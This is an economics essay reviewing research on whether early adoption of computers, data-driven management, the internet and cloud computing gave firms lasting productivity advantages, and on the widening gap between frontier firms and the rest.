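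Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, studied US multinationals operating in Europe, where they faced much the same markets as other firms and could buy the same computers. The US-owned firms got more productivity from their computers than other multinationals did, especially in the industries responsible for faster US productivity growth after 1995. Workplaces that US firms took over also began to get more from their computers, while those that other multinationals took over did not. Bloom and his co-authors attributed most of the difference to how US firms managed people, including how they promoted and rewarded staff and dealt with poor performance.

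The takeovers are useful evidence because a workplace kept much of its equipment, workforce and local market when its owner changed. Owners still choose which workplaces to buy, and US firms might have been better at spotting those with unused potential. But the results fit poorly with the idea that a head start with computers mattered most, since a workplace could improve its results under new managers without having adopted computers any earlier. If managers matter this much, when a firm got its first computer may predict its later productivity as poorly as when a factory got its first electric motor.

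*Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* reports that productivity across the whole economy kept growing in the first five years of this century even though investment in information technology collapsed. This would make sense if firms were still learning to use the computers they had bought in the 1990s, but other causes could also have sustained the growth.

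### Running a factory by its data

A more recent study tracks a management practice that computers made cheaper. Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2016), in *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making*, worked with the US Census Bureau on a survey of manufacturing plants, 78 per cent of which responded. To count as using data-driven decision-making, a plant had to meet all of these conditions:

- its manager chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale for how much data was available to support decisions, and did the same for how much the plant used it;
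- it tracked at least ten performance indicators, such as output, cost or waste;
- it set both short-term and long-term targets.

Between 2005 and 2010, the share of plants that met this standard rose from 11 to 30 per cent. It rose from 13 to 34 per cent among plants at firms with several plants, and from 5 to 15 per cent among single-plant firms. The 2005 figures come from a survey about 2010 that also asked managers to describe their plant five years earlier. Some may have remembered the past as less orderly than it was, which would exaggerate the increase.

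The survey also helps explain who adopted first. Among about 16,300 plants that had not reached the standard in 2005, Brynjolfsson and McElheran found that larger plants were more likely to reach it by 2010. Belonging to a firm with several plants raised the likelihood by about 9 percentage points, after allowing for differences such as the number of employees. Each additional source from which managers learned about new practices, such as suppliers, consultants or new employees, raised it by almost 2 points. Karshenas and Stoneman found a similar pattern for machine tools, where size and information seemed to matter more than any fear of adopting later than rivals.

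Plants were about 5 percentage points less likely to adopt if the person who answered the survey had been there longer than usual, and 7 points less likely if that person was the chief executive. Brynjolfsson and McElheran suggest that such people may rely on their own knowledge or authority instead of data. Plants with generally well-structured management, such as clear rules for promotion, were more likely to adopt, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for size and computer equipment. This weakens the version of the selection argument in which well-run plants adopt new practices first.

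In a companion paper, *Data in Action* (2016), the same two economists measured the effect on performance in more than 18,000 plants. Plants that adopted after 2005 produced about 3 per cent more value added than plants that did not, after allowing for other inputs and each plant's fixed characteristics. The improvement came only after adoption, which makes it less likely that plants adopted once they were already improving. The effect was separate from that of computers themselves, though plants with a lot of computer equipment and skilled workers gained more.

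The early adopters were mostly larger, older plants in firms with several plants, but the measured gain was concentrated among single-plant firms, which tended to adopt later. Large firms may already have had other ways to monitor their plants, so more data would have helped them less. With steam and electricity, by contrast, new mills rather than older ones led adoption. Age was probably much less of an obstacle to using data, because a plant can start doing so without replacing its machinery.

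The performance gap between plants with and without data-driven decision-making shrank over time, for both early and late adopters. Brynjolfsson and McElheran relate this to firms learning and developing the complementary parts of their organisation. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the returns to computers grew over several years, because a firm's own gains can keep growing while its advantage shrinks, provided other firms improve faster. Non-adopters could improve a lot under the survey's definition, which excluded a plant that tracked nine indicators from the adopters even if it met every other condition and had copied most of what they did.

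A shrinking 3 per cent gain is weak evidence for a lasting lead. The figure also may not describe the earliest users well, because it comes from plants that changed their practices between 2005 and 2010. Plants that were already using data-driven decision-making in 2005 saw their advantage shrink, however large it had been.

Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2015) found in *Antecedents And Consequences Of Early Adoption Of Emergent Technologies* that firms that adopted information technology early performed better in both the short and long term, but were no more productive in either. The researchers had expected productivity gains to arrive sooner than with earlier technologies, because computers improve so quickly.

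They also found that firms with spare resources were more likely to adopt early. The technology may therefore not have caused the better performance, because a firm with spare money might have done well anyway. This selection effect is a weaker explanation for the missing productivity gain, since it would normally make early adopters look better than they should. Early users could have paid too much for immature equipment, or used it to win customers without producing more from each worker. In either case, the banks performed better without a matching gain in productivity, so their profits are not good evidence of efficiency.

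### Does computing help once everyone has it?

In 2003 Nicholas Carr argued in the Harvard Business Review article *IT Doesn't Matter* that computers no longer gave firms an advantage over their rivals. He reasoned that an advantage has to come from something scarce. Railways and electricity had once favoured the few firms with access to them, but they became ordinary business costs when everyone could buy them. He argued that the same was happening to computers as software became standardised and suppliers sold the same systems to whole industries. Carr advised firms to spend less on computing, let others try new systems first, and worry more about failures and security than about missed opportunities.

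Carr's main example was American Hospital Supply, a distributor that began taking electronic orders from hospitals in 1976. The system ran on the firm's own mainframe, and for several years no rival had a similar system. From 1978 to 1983 the company's sales grew by 13 per cent a year and its profits by 18 per cent, well above the industry average. The lead lasted about a decade. Personal computers and common networking standards then let other distributors offer something similar, and by the early 1990s the firm's managers regarded their own system as a burden.

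Some of the evidence supports Carr. American banks that were only a few years late with cash machines gained no market share from them, and over one year the typical large firm earned no more from computers than they cost. Brynjolfsson and Hitt also note that when several banks invest in a cash-machine network together, customers get most of the benefit. In their 1997 survey, information systems managers ranked better product quality and new customers above cost savings as reasons to buy computers. If every competitor improves its service in the same way, none can charge more for it, so the improvement never appears in their profits or measured productivity.

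Critics replied that Carr had confused computers with what firms do with them. In a letter to the same magazine, John Seely Brown and John Hagel agreed that buying technology rarely gives a firm an advantage by itself, but argued that firms can gain one by changing how they work. The US-owned workplaces in Europe are good evidence for this view, since they got more from equipment that their competitors could also buy. The 5 per cent difference between firms that combined computers with decentralised work and firms that did neither is also good evidence for it.

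The reply is a better argument for good management than for early adoption. If the advantage comes from how a firm manages people, a well-run company could wait for prices to fall and still overtake a badly run pioneer. It would have less practice with computers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results suggest that such practice could take years to pay off. But cheaper and more standard equipment would make up for some of that, especially after cloud computing let firms rent it.

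Management practices can spread too. The share of plants that met the standard for data-driven decisions nearly tripled in five years, even though using data well takes more than buying the technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitt add that consulting firms are paid to carry such knowledge from one company to another, and that competitors tried to copy Walmart's computerised supply chain "with varying degrees of success". A few firms may therefore keep a lasting lead, because a practice that everyone can see may still be hard to copy.

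Carr's argument is also about whether computers put a firm ahead. Even when a technology no longer does that, a firm without it can fall behind. The American banks that bought cash machines between 1974 and 1979 gained no market share, but a bank that refused to buy any might well have lost some.

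## Did early use of the internet give a lasting lead?

Carr's argument that a technology stops giving an advantage once everyone can buy it fits basic internet access well. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) reports that even before broadband arrived in Norway, any firm with a telephone line could get online through a slow dial-up connection. Access that was so widely available could hardly have kept a firm ahead for years.

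Other uses of the internet were harder to copy. Ordering from suppliers or selling to customers online, for example, could mean changing long-established routines. Cloud computing later let firms rent storage, processing power and software over the internet, and a firm that was early to order online could still be late to adopt it.

### Buying online was easier than selling online

In 1999 the US Census Bureau asked about 35,000 manufacturing plants how they used computer networks. *The Effect of Market Leadership in Business Process Innovation* (McElheran, 2010) used the answers to estimate that 21 per cent of American plants bought goods over the internet, 15 per cent sold them that way and only 6 per cent did both. A plant counted as buying or selling over the internet only if the internet was its main network for online orders, so the figures leave out plants that were just trying it.

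Buying online was a modest change for plants, which mostly used it for goods like lubricants, spare parts and office supplies. They could change how they ordered these without disturbing production. Market analysts estimated that processing such a purchase cost $75 to $175 by the usual methods and $10 to $15 with the new software.

Selling online affected the goods a plant depended on for its income. The plant had to agree with its customers on how orders would work and what information to exchange, and its distributors often feared losing business. Even successful projects were expensive. The toolmaker Milacron opened an online store in January 1999 after ten months of work by more than 120 people. It spent as much on consultants and adapting the software as it did on the software licence.

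*Do Market Leaders Lead in Business Process Innovation* (McElheran, 2015), the published version of the study, examines whether market leaders adopted these practices first. The table, drawn from a summary in *Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (McElheran, 2017), gives the results for plants in the top quarter by market share. It includes enterprise resource planning, software that links a firm's accounts, stock and production records and is known for being difficult to install.

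| Practice | Who had to change their routines | Market leaders' likelihood of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Buying online | Mainly the plant's purchasing staff | 20 per cent higher |
| Enterprise resource planning | Departments throughout the firm | 48 per cent higher |
| Selling online | The plant and its customers | 36 per cent lower |

Leaders were willing to make difficult changes inside their own firms, so difficulty alone can't explain why they avoided selling online. McElheran argues that a large firm has more customers who must adapt and more sales to lose if they object. Two further results support this. Leaders were less reluctant where weak competition made it safer to ask customers to adapt, and their reluctance disappeared where customers were in areas with a lot of technological skill.

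About 14 per cent of plants already exchanged orders through electronic data interchange, an older and more expensive system that ran on private networks. These plants were over 5 percentage points less likely to sell over the internet, probably because switching was costly. But they were already trading electronically, so it would be partly wrong to class them as late adopters. The reluctance of market leaders remained after McElheran accounted for these systems.

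The results make early and late users harder to compare. Large, established plants were overrepresented among the first to buy online, and smaller plants among the first to sell online. When McElheran combined buying and selling into one measure of online business, a plant's market share no longer predicted whether it adopted. Plants in the top fifth by total factor productivity were only 1.3 percentage points more likely to buy online, and productivity had no clear relationship with selling online.

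McElheran argues that smaller firms could have used online sales to overtake larger competitors. The survey covers only one year, so it can't show whether any did. Their opportunity may have been brief, because the leaders' main reason for waiting would have weakened as customers got used to ordering online.

### Broadband reaches Norway

Norway's government set out to make broadband available nationwide, but because of limited funding and mountainous terrain, the network reached municipalities at different times. A few cities had some coverage by 2000. Many municipalities had none in the first few years, and most had fairly high coverage by 2005. Akerman and colleagues used these differences as an instrument for whether firms adopted broadband between 2001 and 2007.

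The method works only if broadband did not arrive first where firms were already about to improve. Akerman and colleagues found that its timing was unrelated to local industry, workers' skills or earlier growth in wages and jobs. Towns tended to get broadband earlier until 2002, but the results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for this or left out the largest cities.

The study measured availability by the share of a municipality's households that could get broadband, because it had no such figures for firms. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, another 2.3 per cent of firms adopted broadband, and firms' output rose by about 0.4 per cent for the same inputs. If all the extra output came from the new adopters, each of them would have produced about 17 per cent more (0.4 divided by 0.023). That figure is very rough, since the two estimates come from different samples, but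 it suggests a larger gain than the 10 per cent or so that North Carolina's cotton mills got from electricity.

The average conceals large differences between firms. To find out which ones gained, Akerman and colleagues used a Cobb-Douglas production function with two kinds of labour:

log Y = a + k × log K + u × log U + s × log S

Here Y is value added, K is capital, U is the wages paid to workers without a degree, and S is the wages paid to graduates. In the equation, the four numbers a, k, u and s can all change when a firm adopts broadband.

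| Rise in value added from 1 per cent more of each input | Without broadband | With broadband |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' wages | 0.07 per cent | 0.26 per cent |
| Other workers' wages | 0.66 per cent | 0.53 per cent |
| Capital | 0.09 per cent | 0.11 per cent |

By these estimates, a firm that doubled its spending on graduates would produce about 5 per cent more without broadband and 20 per cent more with it. The change for capital is too small to distinguish from zero. Broadband seems to have helped graduates with work such as solving problems and communicating, while replacing some of other workers' routine tasks. Graduates' wages rose by only about a fifth as much as the value of their work, so firms kept most of the gain, at least at first.

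Firms with more graduates and more computers also adopted broadband sooner once they could get it. This helps explain how an early adopter could stay ahead after everyone had the same connection. It would get more from broadband as long as it had more skilled staff, and a late adopter could match it only by hiring or training people. But the lead would then come from the firm's workforce, not its early start.

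Akerman and colleagues estimated the effect of having broadband, but did not compare early and late adopters after both had used it for several years. They warn that their main estimates describe firms that adopted quickly, and may not apply to other firms or to the longer run. McElheran's survey has no later data on the same plants, so neither study can show how long a head start lasted.

### The counties that gained

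Evidence from US counties also suggests that the internet brought the largest gains where there were already many skilled workers. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) compared counties' wage growth between 1995 and 2000 with local firms' investment in advanced internet technology. More investment was associated with substantially faster wage growth in only 6 per cent of counties, which were already rich, well educated and heavily populated, and had many firms in industries that relied on information technology. In the other 94 per cent, investment and wage growth appeared unrelated.

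In the working-paper version, Forman and colleagues estimate that advanced internet technology explains more than half of the difference in wage growth between the successful counties and the rest. This may overstate what the internet did for the firms that used it. The late 1990s were boom years for technology companies, so wages in counties with many of them would probably have risen quickly even if local firms had used the internet no more than firms elsewhere. The study also stops in 2000, too early to show whether other counties caught up.

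Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The diffusion of new technologies*, studied new technologies in general over a much longer period. They searched patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors for phrases associated with new technologies, then tracked where the related jobs appeared. Two places, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, produced 56 per cent of the technologies that turned out to matter most to the economy.

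As a technology matured, employers in other places began hiring people to work with it, and a growing share of the jobs needed less skill. Kalyani and colleagues estimate that the jobs take about 50 years to spread fully, though this is presumably a projection, since data on job advertisements are unlikely to go back that far. Highly skilled jobs spread most slowly and remained centred for decades in the places that pioneered the technology.

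A lead of several decades is far longer than any found in the studies of firms, but it is a lead held by places, and many of the jobs are probably at companies that develop technology rather than just use it. VoxEU's *How disruptive technologies diffuse*, which discusses an earlier version of the research, leaves open which firms provide the jobs. The original pioneers may have grown into major employers, or established companies may have moved jobs to these places. If newcomers provide most of the jobs, Silicon Valley could keep its lead even as the firms that created it disappear.

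### Renting instead of buying

A firm that runs its own servers pays for them whether it uses them or not. Suppose owning a system costs $50,000 a year and renting an equivalent service costs $1 per order. Owning then costs 25 cents an order for a firm with 200,000 orders a year, and $5 an order for a firm with 10,000. Renting reduces the small firm's cost to $1, the same as any other customer's. The large firm gains nothing from renting at that price, though cloud providers may be able to offer it a lower one. *China Cloud Computing* notes that providers benefit from economies of scale and save their customers the cost of maintaining hardware.

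Renting also protects a firm that may not survive. Suppose a start-up needs equipment that costs $150,000, lasts three years and has no resale value, and that it could rent the same capacity for $60,000 a year. Renting for all three years would cost $180,000, so a firm that is sure to survive should buy. But if the start-up has an even chance of closing after one year, the expected cost of renting is $120,000, which is $30,000 less than buying.

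*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2024) found evidence for this second advantage. Jin and McElheran used data on more than 26,000 US manufacturing plants each year from 2006 to 2014, and compared spending on outside computer services with investment in the plants' own computers. Among plants no more than five years old, those that spent 1 per cent more on outside services had about 0.007 per cent higher sales for the same inputs. Older plants showed no gain. When they compared each plant with itself over time, the figures were 0.009 per cent for young plants and 0.001 per cent for older ones.

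These percentages look tiny because plants spent so little on outside computer services. The average young plant had sales of $30 million and spent about $20,000 on these services. The first estimate implies that spending another $20,000 would raise its sales by about $145,000, with no increase in any other input. Computer services alone seem unlikely to pay back seven times their cost, so plants that bought more of them may have been improving in other ways too. However, Jin and McElheran tested for this in several ways and concluded that the services did raise productivity.

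The data include all outside computer services, such as advice and training, and do not separate out cloud services. The timing suggests the cloud mattered, because young plants gained nothing measurable from outside computer services until after 2009, around when the cloud became good enough for general business use.

Uncertainty explained the pattern better than plant size or lack of money did. Even older plants got more from outside services when conditions were uncertain. New plants owned by existing companies benefited too, but only if the industry was new to the company.

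Outside services also made young plants more likely to survive, while investing early in their own computers made them less likely to. Young plants that survived got about as much from their own computers as older plants did. The benefit of outside services faded quickly as plants aged, so these services seem to have helped new plants through their riskiest years without giving them a permanent advantage.

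### British firms and the cloud

In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, a 2025 journal article, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis measured cloud use directly, combining surveys of 8,251 British firms from 2008, 2013 and 2015. To deal with selection, they used the arrival of fibre broadband, which made sending data to the cloud much faster. Engineers equipped about 30 per cent of Britain's telephone exchanges for fibre between 2009 and 2014. The service was slower for firms at the end of a long cable, so the cloud could be more useful to one firm than to another on the same exchange. These differences predicted which firms adopted the cloud.

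The effects depended on a firm's age. Firms no more than ten years old in 2008 increased their sales, employment and labour productivity when they adopted the cloud. Older firms did not grow, and their productivity gains were weak. They closed some of their sites and opened fewer new ones. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank's summary of an early draft, put the gain for young firms at 13 per cent more annual employment growth than at similar firms that did not yet have fast enough broadband.

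Young firms benefited more from the cloud but were not quicker to adopt it. Over the whole sample, 17 per cent of young firms used it, compared with 24 per cent of older firms. This fits poorly with Hornbeck and colleagues' suggestion that small entrants would adopt the cloud immediately. However, DeStefano and colleagues cite research by Bloom and Pierri in which young and small firms adopted the cloud faster than they had adopted earlier kinds of computing.

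The two age groups also seem to have used the cloud for different purposes. Older firms that adopted it invested 48 per cent less per employee in their own computing equipment, while young firms did not invest noticeably less. Older firms could use the cloud instead of buying equipment. Many young firms presumably had little to replace, and used the cloud to do things they could not have afforded before. This comparison does not use the fibre instrument, but DeStefano and colleagues report that the finding holds when they do.

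The study lacks data on capital, so it can't show whether TFP rose. The surveys also end in 2015, when many British firms had yet to adopt the cloud. The study therefore measures the gains of fairly early users, which may have shrunk once their competitors were renting the same services.

### Which differences could last?

The connection itself was the part of the internet least likely to give a firm a lasting lead. Even broadband reached most of Norway within about five years, and firms in the last municipalities to get it could then buy the same service as firms in Oslo. Renting computing also makes a lead based on equipment harder to keep, because a new firm can start with current equipment and pay only for what it uses.

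Advanced uses were a more plausible source of lasting differences, because they depended on skilled staff and customers willing to change, which an early start did not guarantee. A firm that went online in 1996 with few graduates would probably have gained less from broadband than a rival with many graduates that connected in 2003. To measure the effect of the early start itself, researchers would have to compare firms with similar workforces that connected in different years, and follow them long after all were online.

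## Did leading firms pull away, and were they the same firms?

Studies of a single technology often follow firms for only a few years. Some economists have instead compared the most productive firms with all the others while computers and the internet were spreading, without tracking which firms adopted what. If new technology gives some firms a lasting lead, the gap between the top firms and the rest should grow. It did grow, at least until the early 2010s. But the top firms were not necessarily early adopters, and many of them were replaced by others from one year to the next.

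### The top 5 per cent and the rest

In *The Best versus the Rest* (2019, first released in 2016), Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal used company accounts from 24 countries, most of them rich, for 1997 to 2014. In each industry and year, they ranked firms from all the countries together by productivity and called the top 5 per cent the global frontier. A typical industry had about 80 frontier firms, and a very large one such as retailing had 400 or 500. They left out firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer because the database covers small firms poorly. For the United States, it includes few companies that aren't listed on the stock market.

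| Labour productivity, 2001 to 2013 | Frontier firms, growth per year (%) | All other firms, growth per year (%) | Widening of the gap over the period (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 47 |

In 2013 a typical frontier manufacturer produced about 3.6 times as much per worker as a typical firm below the frontier. The growth rates in the table imply that the ratio was about 2.8 in 2001. That increase is much larger than the gains researchers have found from adopting any one technology. For example, North Carolina's cotton mills gained about 10 per cent from electricity, and American plants gained about 3 per cent from basing decisions on data. Even if every frontier firm, and no other firm, had adopted a technology as useful as electricity was to the mills, that would explain only about a third of the increase in the manufacturing gap.

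More equipment does not explain the gap, since it was about as wide in total factor productivity, which accounts for capital. Profit shifting between branches of multinationals, which can make one branch look productive at another's expense, does not explain it either, because the gap still widened when Andrews and colleagues left out every firm that belonged to a larger group.

Frontier firms pulled away in TFP by about 2 per cent a year in manufacturing and 3 per cent in services generally, but by about 6 per cent in data services, which include web hosting and internet portals. The data services figure is weak evidence about firms that merely use technology, because Google is in that industry, and Microsoft and Amazon are also among the frontier firms in digital services. The figures for manufacturing and other services are more relevant to users.

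### Did the top rise or the bottom fall?

The productivity gap between firms can widen because strong firms speed up or because weak firms fall behind. Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo (2024), in *The great divergence(s)*, studied 12 countries with data representing firms of every size. They too found a growing gap, but mainly because the least productive firms fell further behind. An earlier report with the same title from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covered 16 countries and found that the most productive firms had pulled away only in services, and only after 2005.

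That seems to contradict Andrews and colleagues, who found the frontier pulling away in manufacturing as well. The results probably differ because the studies measure different things. Andrews and colleagues left out most small firms, which are common at the bottom of the productivity ranking. Their frontier is also global, whereas the OECD's data come from separate national sources that researchers cannot pool into one ranking. If Italy's best manufacturers grow at the same rate as other Italian manufacturers, but the best in the world grow faster, Italian manufacturers will fall further behind the global frontier even though the gap within Italy stays the same.

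*Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (van Ark, 2026) reports that the most productive firms in each European country have long lagged behind the global frontier, and that the gap between Europe's own leading and lagging firms has also grown. Van Ark also finds that productivity growth at the global frontier has stayed fairly strong and may even have sped up recently. A firm can therefore be well ahead of its domestic rivals and still be losing ground to the best firms abroad.

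### Do weaker firms still catch up?

To see whether catch-up had slowed, Andrews and colleagues used a version of the growth test, which looks at whether less productive firms grow faster:

TFP growth = c × gap + g × frontier growth + other influences

The gap is the previous year's difference in log TFP between the frontier and the firm, and c is the catch-up rate. The estimated catch-up rate fell from 0.147 in the late 1990s to 0.106 in 2010–2014. If one firm was about 40 per cent less productive than another in the same industry, its TFP would have grown about 7 percentage points a year faster than the other's in the first period, but only about 5 points faster in the second. Most of the fall had happened by 2007, so the financial crisis can't have been the main cause.

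The catch-up rate compares firms that are far behind with firms that are less far behind, so it does not mean that the average firm was closing in on the frontier. The average firm below the frontier was barely growing in the later period, but reading the rate that way would imply that a firm with a third of the frontier's productivity gained more than 10 per cent a year even then. Part of the rate presumably reflects firms recovering from a bad year, and the test can't include firms that closed.

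Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Last but Not Least*, looked more closely at the weakest firms. They studied 13 countries between 1995 and 2014, again with data representing firms of every size, and defined laggards as the least productive 40 per cent of firms in each country, industry and year. These firms employed almost 30 per cent of workers but produced less than 12 per cent of output. Many were very small, and the average firm in the bottom tenth had about six employees.

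Lagging firms tended to catch up with the top tenth of firms in their own country and industry, but the estimated rate of catch-up was slower in industries that relied heavily on digital technology or skilled workers.

| Type of industry | Catch-up rate, labour productivity | Catch-up rate, TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Less digital | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| More digital | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Services that need less knowledge | 0.22 | 0.18 |
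| Services that need more knowledge | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Recovery from bad years could produce some catch-up in every industry, so Berlingieri and colleagues repeated the test with growth measured over periods of up to five years, which reduces the effect of a single bad year. Laggards still caught up more slowly in digital industries. The result also held when they removed the industries that make computers, software and telecommunications, so technology companies alone don't explain it.

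Young laggards caught up faster than old ones, which suggests that firms of different ages lag for different reasons. A two-year-old firm may be unproductive because it is still finding customers and training its staff, while a twenty-year-old firm with the same output per worker has failed to improve despite having had plenty of time. If late adopters are mostly new firms, their prospects are probably better than their current productivity suggests.

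The researchers then compared countries to find out what was holding laggards back. Laggards caught up faster where more workers had the level of schooling their jobs required, perhaps especially in digital industries. Where small firms paid much higher interest rates than large ones, catch-up was slower in digital industries but not in less digital ones, probably because a bank can seize a lathe if a borrower fails to repay but can recover very little from staff training or half-finished software. Laggards in digital industries also did better where governments paid for a larger share of business research. These comparisons cannot prove cause and effect, because countries with cheap loans for small firms differ in many other ways.

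Laggards caught up slightly more slowly in industries that bought more computer services from outside, which fits poorly with the idea that renting computing puts small firms on an equal footing. Berlingieri and colleagues suggest that firms may need some equipment and skills of their own before such services help them. They also found that large firms' lead over small ones in using cloud services had grown over time, even though anyone could rent them. This is consistent with the finding that young British firms grew after adopting the cloud, since a service can help the firms that use it while many weak firms never adopt it.

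### Why did the gap widen?

One explanation is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Berlingieri and colleagues describe work by Akcigit and Ates, who concluded that this slower diffusion was the most powerful cause of several trends, including weaker productivity growth, more concentrated markets and fewer young firms. In their account, laggards invest less because they have little hope of catching up, and leaders then innovate less because nobody is close behind them.

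The fall in the catch-up rate supports the first half of this account, but the second half fits less well because productivity at the global frontier was growing by about 3 per cent a year. It might have grown faster with closer competition. The catch-up rate also can't show why knowledge spread more slowly. Leaders may have become better at protecting what they know, or their methods may have become harder to copy because they depend more on skilled staff, software and good organisation.

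A second explanation is that digital technology favours large firms, since copying a program costs almost nothing. Berlingieri and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Bessen, that found wider productivity gaps, higher concentration or higher profit margins in industries that rely on digital technology and similar investments. They also cite work by Lashkari and colleagues on how new technology spreads faster in large firms than in small ones.

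If scale were the main cause, frontier firms should be large and growing, but the evidence for this is mixed. Their share of sales rose, most of all in digital services. However, their workforces grew at about the same rate as those of other firms, and in services they did not employ noticeably more people to begin with. Software firms can reach many customers with few employees, though this is harder for a hotel or an engineering consultancy. When Berlingieri and colleagues accounted for industry concentration, laggards still caught up more slowly in digital industries.

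New equipment does not always help large firms more than small ones. *The Unequal Implications of Industry 4.0 Adoption* (Lamperti, Lavoratori and Castellani, 2023) cites a study of Spanish firms from 2008 to 2015 in which robots were associated with about 3 per cent higher productivity at small and medium-sized firms and no gain at large ones. Scale therefore seems to explain the extreme gaps in data services well, but gaps elsewhere less well.

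The third explanation is weak competition, which lets poorly run firms survive without improving. Andrews and colleagues found that firms over ten years old that had lost money for at least two years in a row became more likely to stay open, and that the share of young firms fell. Unproductive firms that stay open lower the average productivity of firms behind the frontier, so the gap can widen even if the leading firms change nothing.

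They tested this explanation with data on regulation in ten service industries, such as electricity, air transport, retailing and accounting, in 14 countries. Governments were removing restrictions on competition at different speeds, so the researchers could compare five-year changes in regulation with changes in the productivity gap. The gap grew less where governments removed more restrictions. In legal and accounting services, it widened by 3.8 per cent a year, but the researchers estimate it would have widened by 2.1 per cent if those professions had opened up as quickly as telecommunications did. On average, slow reform accounted for about 40 per cent of the widening in the services they examined.

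Weak firms might have caused the regulation by lobbying for protection from better ones. To deal with this, Andrews and colleagues used reforms in other countries to predict reform at home, since a government may feel pressure to follow its neighbours for reasons unrelated to how its own service firms are performing. The estimated effect became larger but less precise. This is the best evidence for any of the three explanations, but it covers only regulated services and leaves more than half of the widening there unexplained.

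The explanations also overlap. A firm protected from competition has less reason to spend years learning to use new software, so it would appear in the data as a case of slow diffusion.

### Were the leaders more productive, or just more expensive?

Productivity measures based on sales rise when firms raise prices, so frontier firms might have appeared to pull away in the 2000s only because they gained market power and charged more.

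Andrews and colleagues tried to remove this effect by estimating each firm's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit, and subtracting the log of the markup from the log of TFP. If a firm's measured TFP rises by 20 per cent and its markup by 5 per cent, its corrected TFP rises by about 15 per cent. The gap between frontier firms and the rest widened by a similar amount after the correction. Rising markups accounted for roughly a third of the widening in services before the financial crisis, but most of the increase in markups later reversed. Markups played little part in manufacturing.

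The correction is only as accurate as the estimated markups, which come from the same company accounts as the productivity figures. Even so, the catch-up rate fell more when measured with corrected TFP, which is reassuring. If leading firms had only been raising their prices, removing the effect of prices should have made the fall smaller.

Unrecorded investment is harder to rule out. The accounts include some spending on software and research, but not the value of brands, staff training or better organisation. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that leading firms may have been investing more in these things, and at a faster pace. If so, part of the gap was a return on complementary investment.

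Ranking firms by one year's results can also put ordinary firms at the frontier because they had a lucky year. If firms' results became more volatile, the top 5 per cent would look better every year. But the gap still widened when the researchers ranked firms by three-year averages. They also calculated that volatility would have had to be about twice as high as it was to cause the widening alone, and that the frontier would then have grown several times faster than it did.

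Industries in which the gap between leading firms and the rest widened faster tended to have slower productivity growth overall. On average, the widening was associated with growth about 0.6 percentage points a year lower. A widening gap could have been good for the economy as a whole if the leaders had been raising productivity while the others stood still. The slower growth makes it difficult to explain the gap only by leading firms' unusually good use of new technology, and suggests that something was also going wrong at the other firms.

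### Countries that start sooner but use less

A similar pattern appears among countries, where the date a technology is first used has become a poor guide to how intensively people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied the spread of 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in up to 139 countries over two centuries. Their trend lines imply that Western countries began using a technology invented in 1820 after about 37 years, and other countries after about 79. For a technology invented in 1983, the delays were about 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, the gap in intensity of use widened. After allowing for income and the later start, other countries used the 1820 technology about 55 per cent as intensively as Western ones, but the 1983 technology only about 24 per cent. Comin and Mestieri calculate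 that these two trends explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, with the widening gap in intensity responsible in the twentieth century. The causes may not carry over to firms.

Recent factory equipment seems to have widened productivity differences between countries too. Lamperti and colleagues compared 13 manufacturing industries in 14 European countries from 2009 to 2019, using imports to measure each industry's spending on advanced robots, 3D printers and internet-connected machines. The equipment raised TFP growth, but mostly in countries already close to the technological frontier. The OECD (2026) reports in its compendium of productivity statistics that TFP growth within the same industry has differed more between countries since 2000, most visibly in digital industries. Both findings compare whole industries, so they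 can't be used to tell which firms gained.

### Were the leaders the same firms?

The frontier consists of whichever firms are most productive at the time, so it can rise even when a firm that was on it declines. Suppose firm A leads an industry with an output of 100 per worker, and firm B produces 80. The next year B improves to 110 and A slips to 90. The frontier has risen by 10 per cent, although A has become 10 per cent less productive.

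The table uses Berlingieri and colleagues' figures for firms in 13 countries, grouped by their labour productivity in a given year. The last column gives the average change over the following year for surviving firms, as a difference in logarithms.

| Position in country and industry | Output per worker (middle group = 1) | Change in the following year (log difference × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | 0.21 | +38 |
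| Next 30 per cent | 0.64 | +9 |
| Middle 20 per cent | 1.00 | −1 |
| Next 30 per cent | 1.52 | −7 |
| Top tenth | 3.33 | −18 |

On average, a firm in the top tenth for productivity was about 16 per cent less productive a year later. Much of this drop is probably temporary good luck ending. So the frontier that Andrews and colleagues report growing by about 3 per cent a year was a changing group of firms. Each year some leaders dropped back, and others replaced them at a slightly higher level.

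Andrews and colleagues measured this turnover directly by checking where each year's frontier firms had ranked, by TFP, the year before.

| Share of frontier firms that had ranked in the | 2001 to 2003 (%) | 2011 to 2013 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 per cent the year before, manufacturing | 53 | 59 |
| Top 20 per cent the year before, manufacturing | 74 | 79 |
| Top 5 per cent the year before, services | 48 | 55 |
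| Top 20 per cent the year before, services | 69 | 77 |

Over 40 per cent of the firms at the frontier were new to it each year, even in the later period. But most of the newcomers had already been close to the frontier, and it was becoming harder for firms from the lower 80 per cent to reach the top. Persistence at the top is lower after correcting for markups, but it shows a similar rise, so leaders did not become more secure just by charging more.

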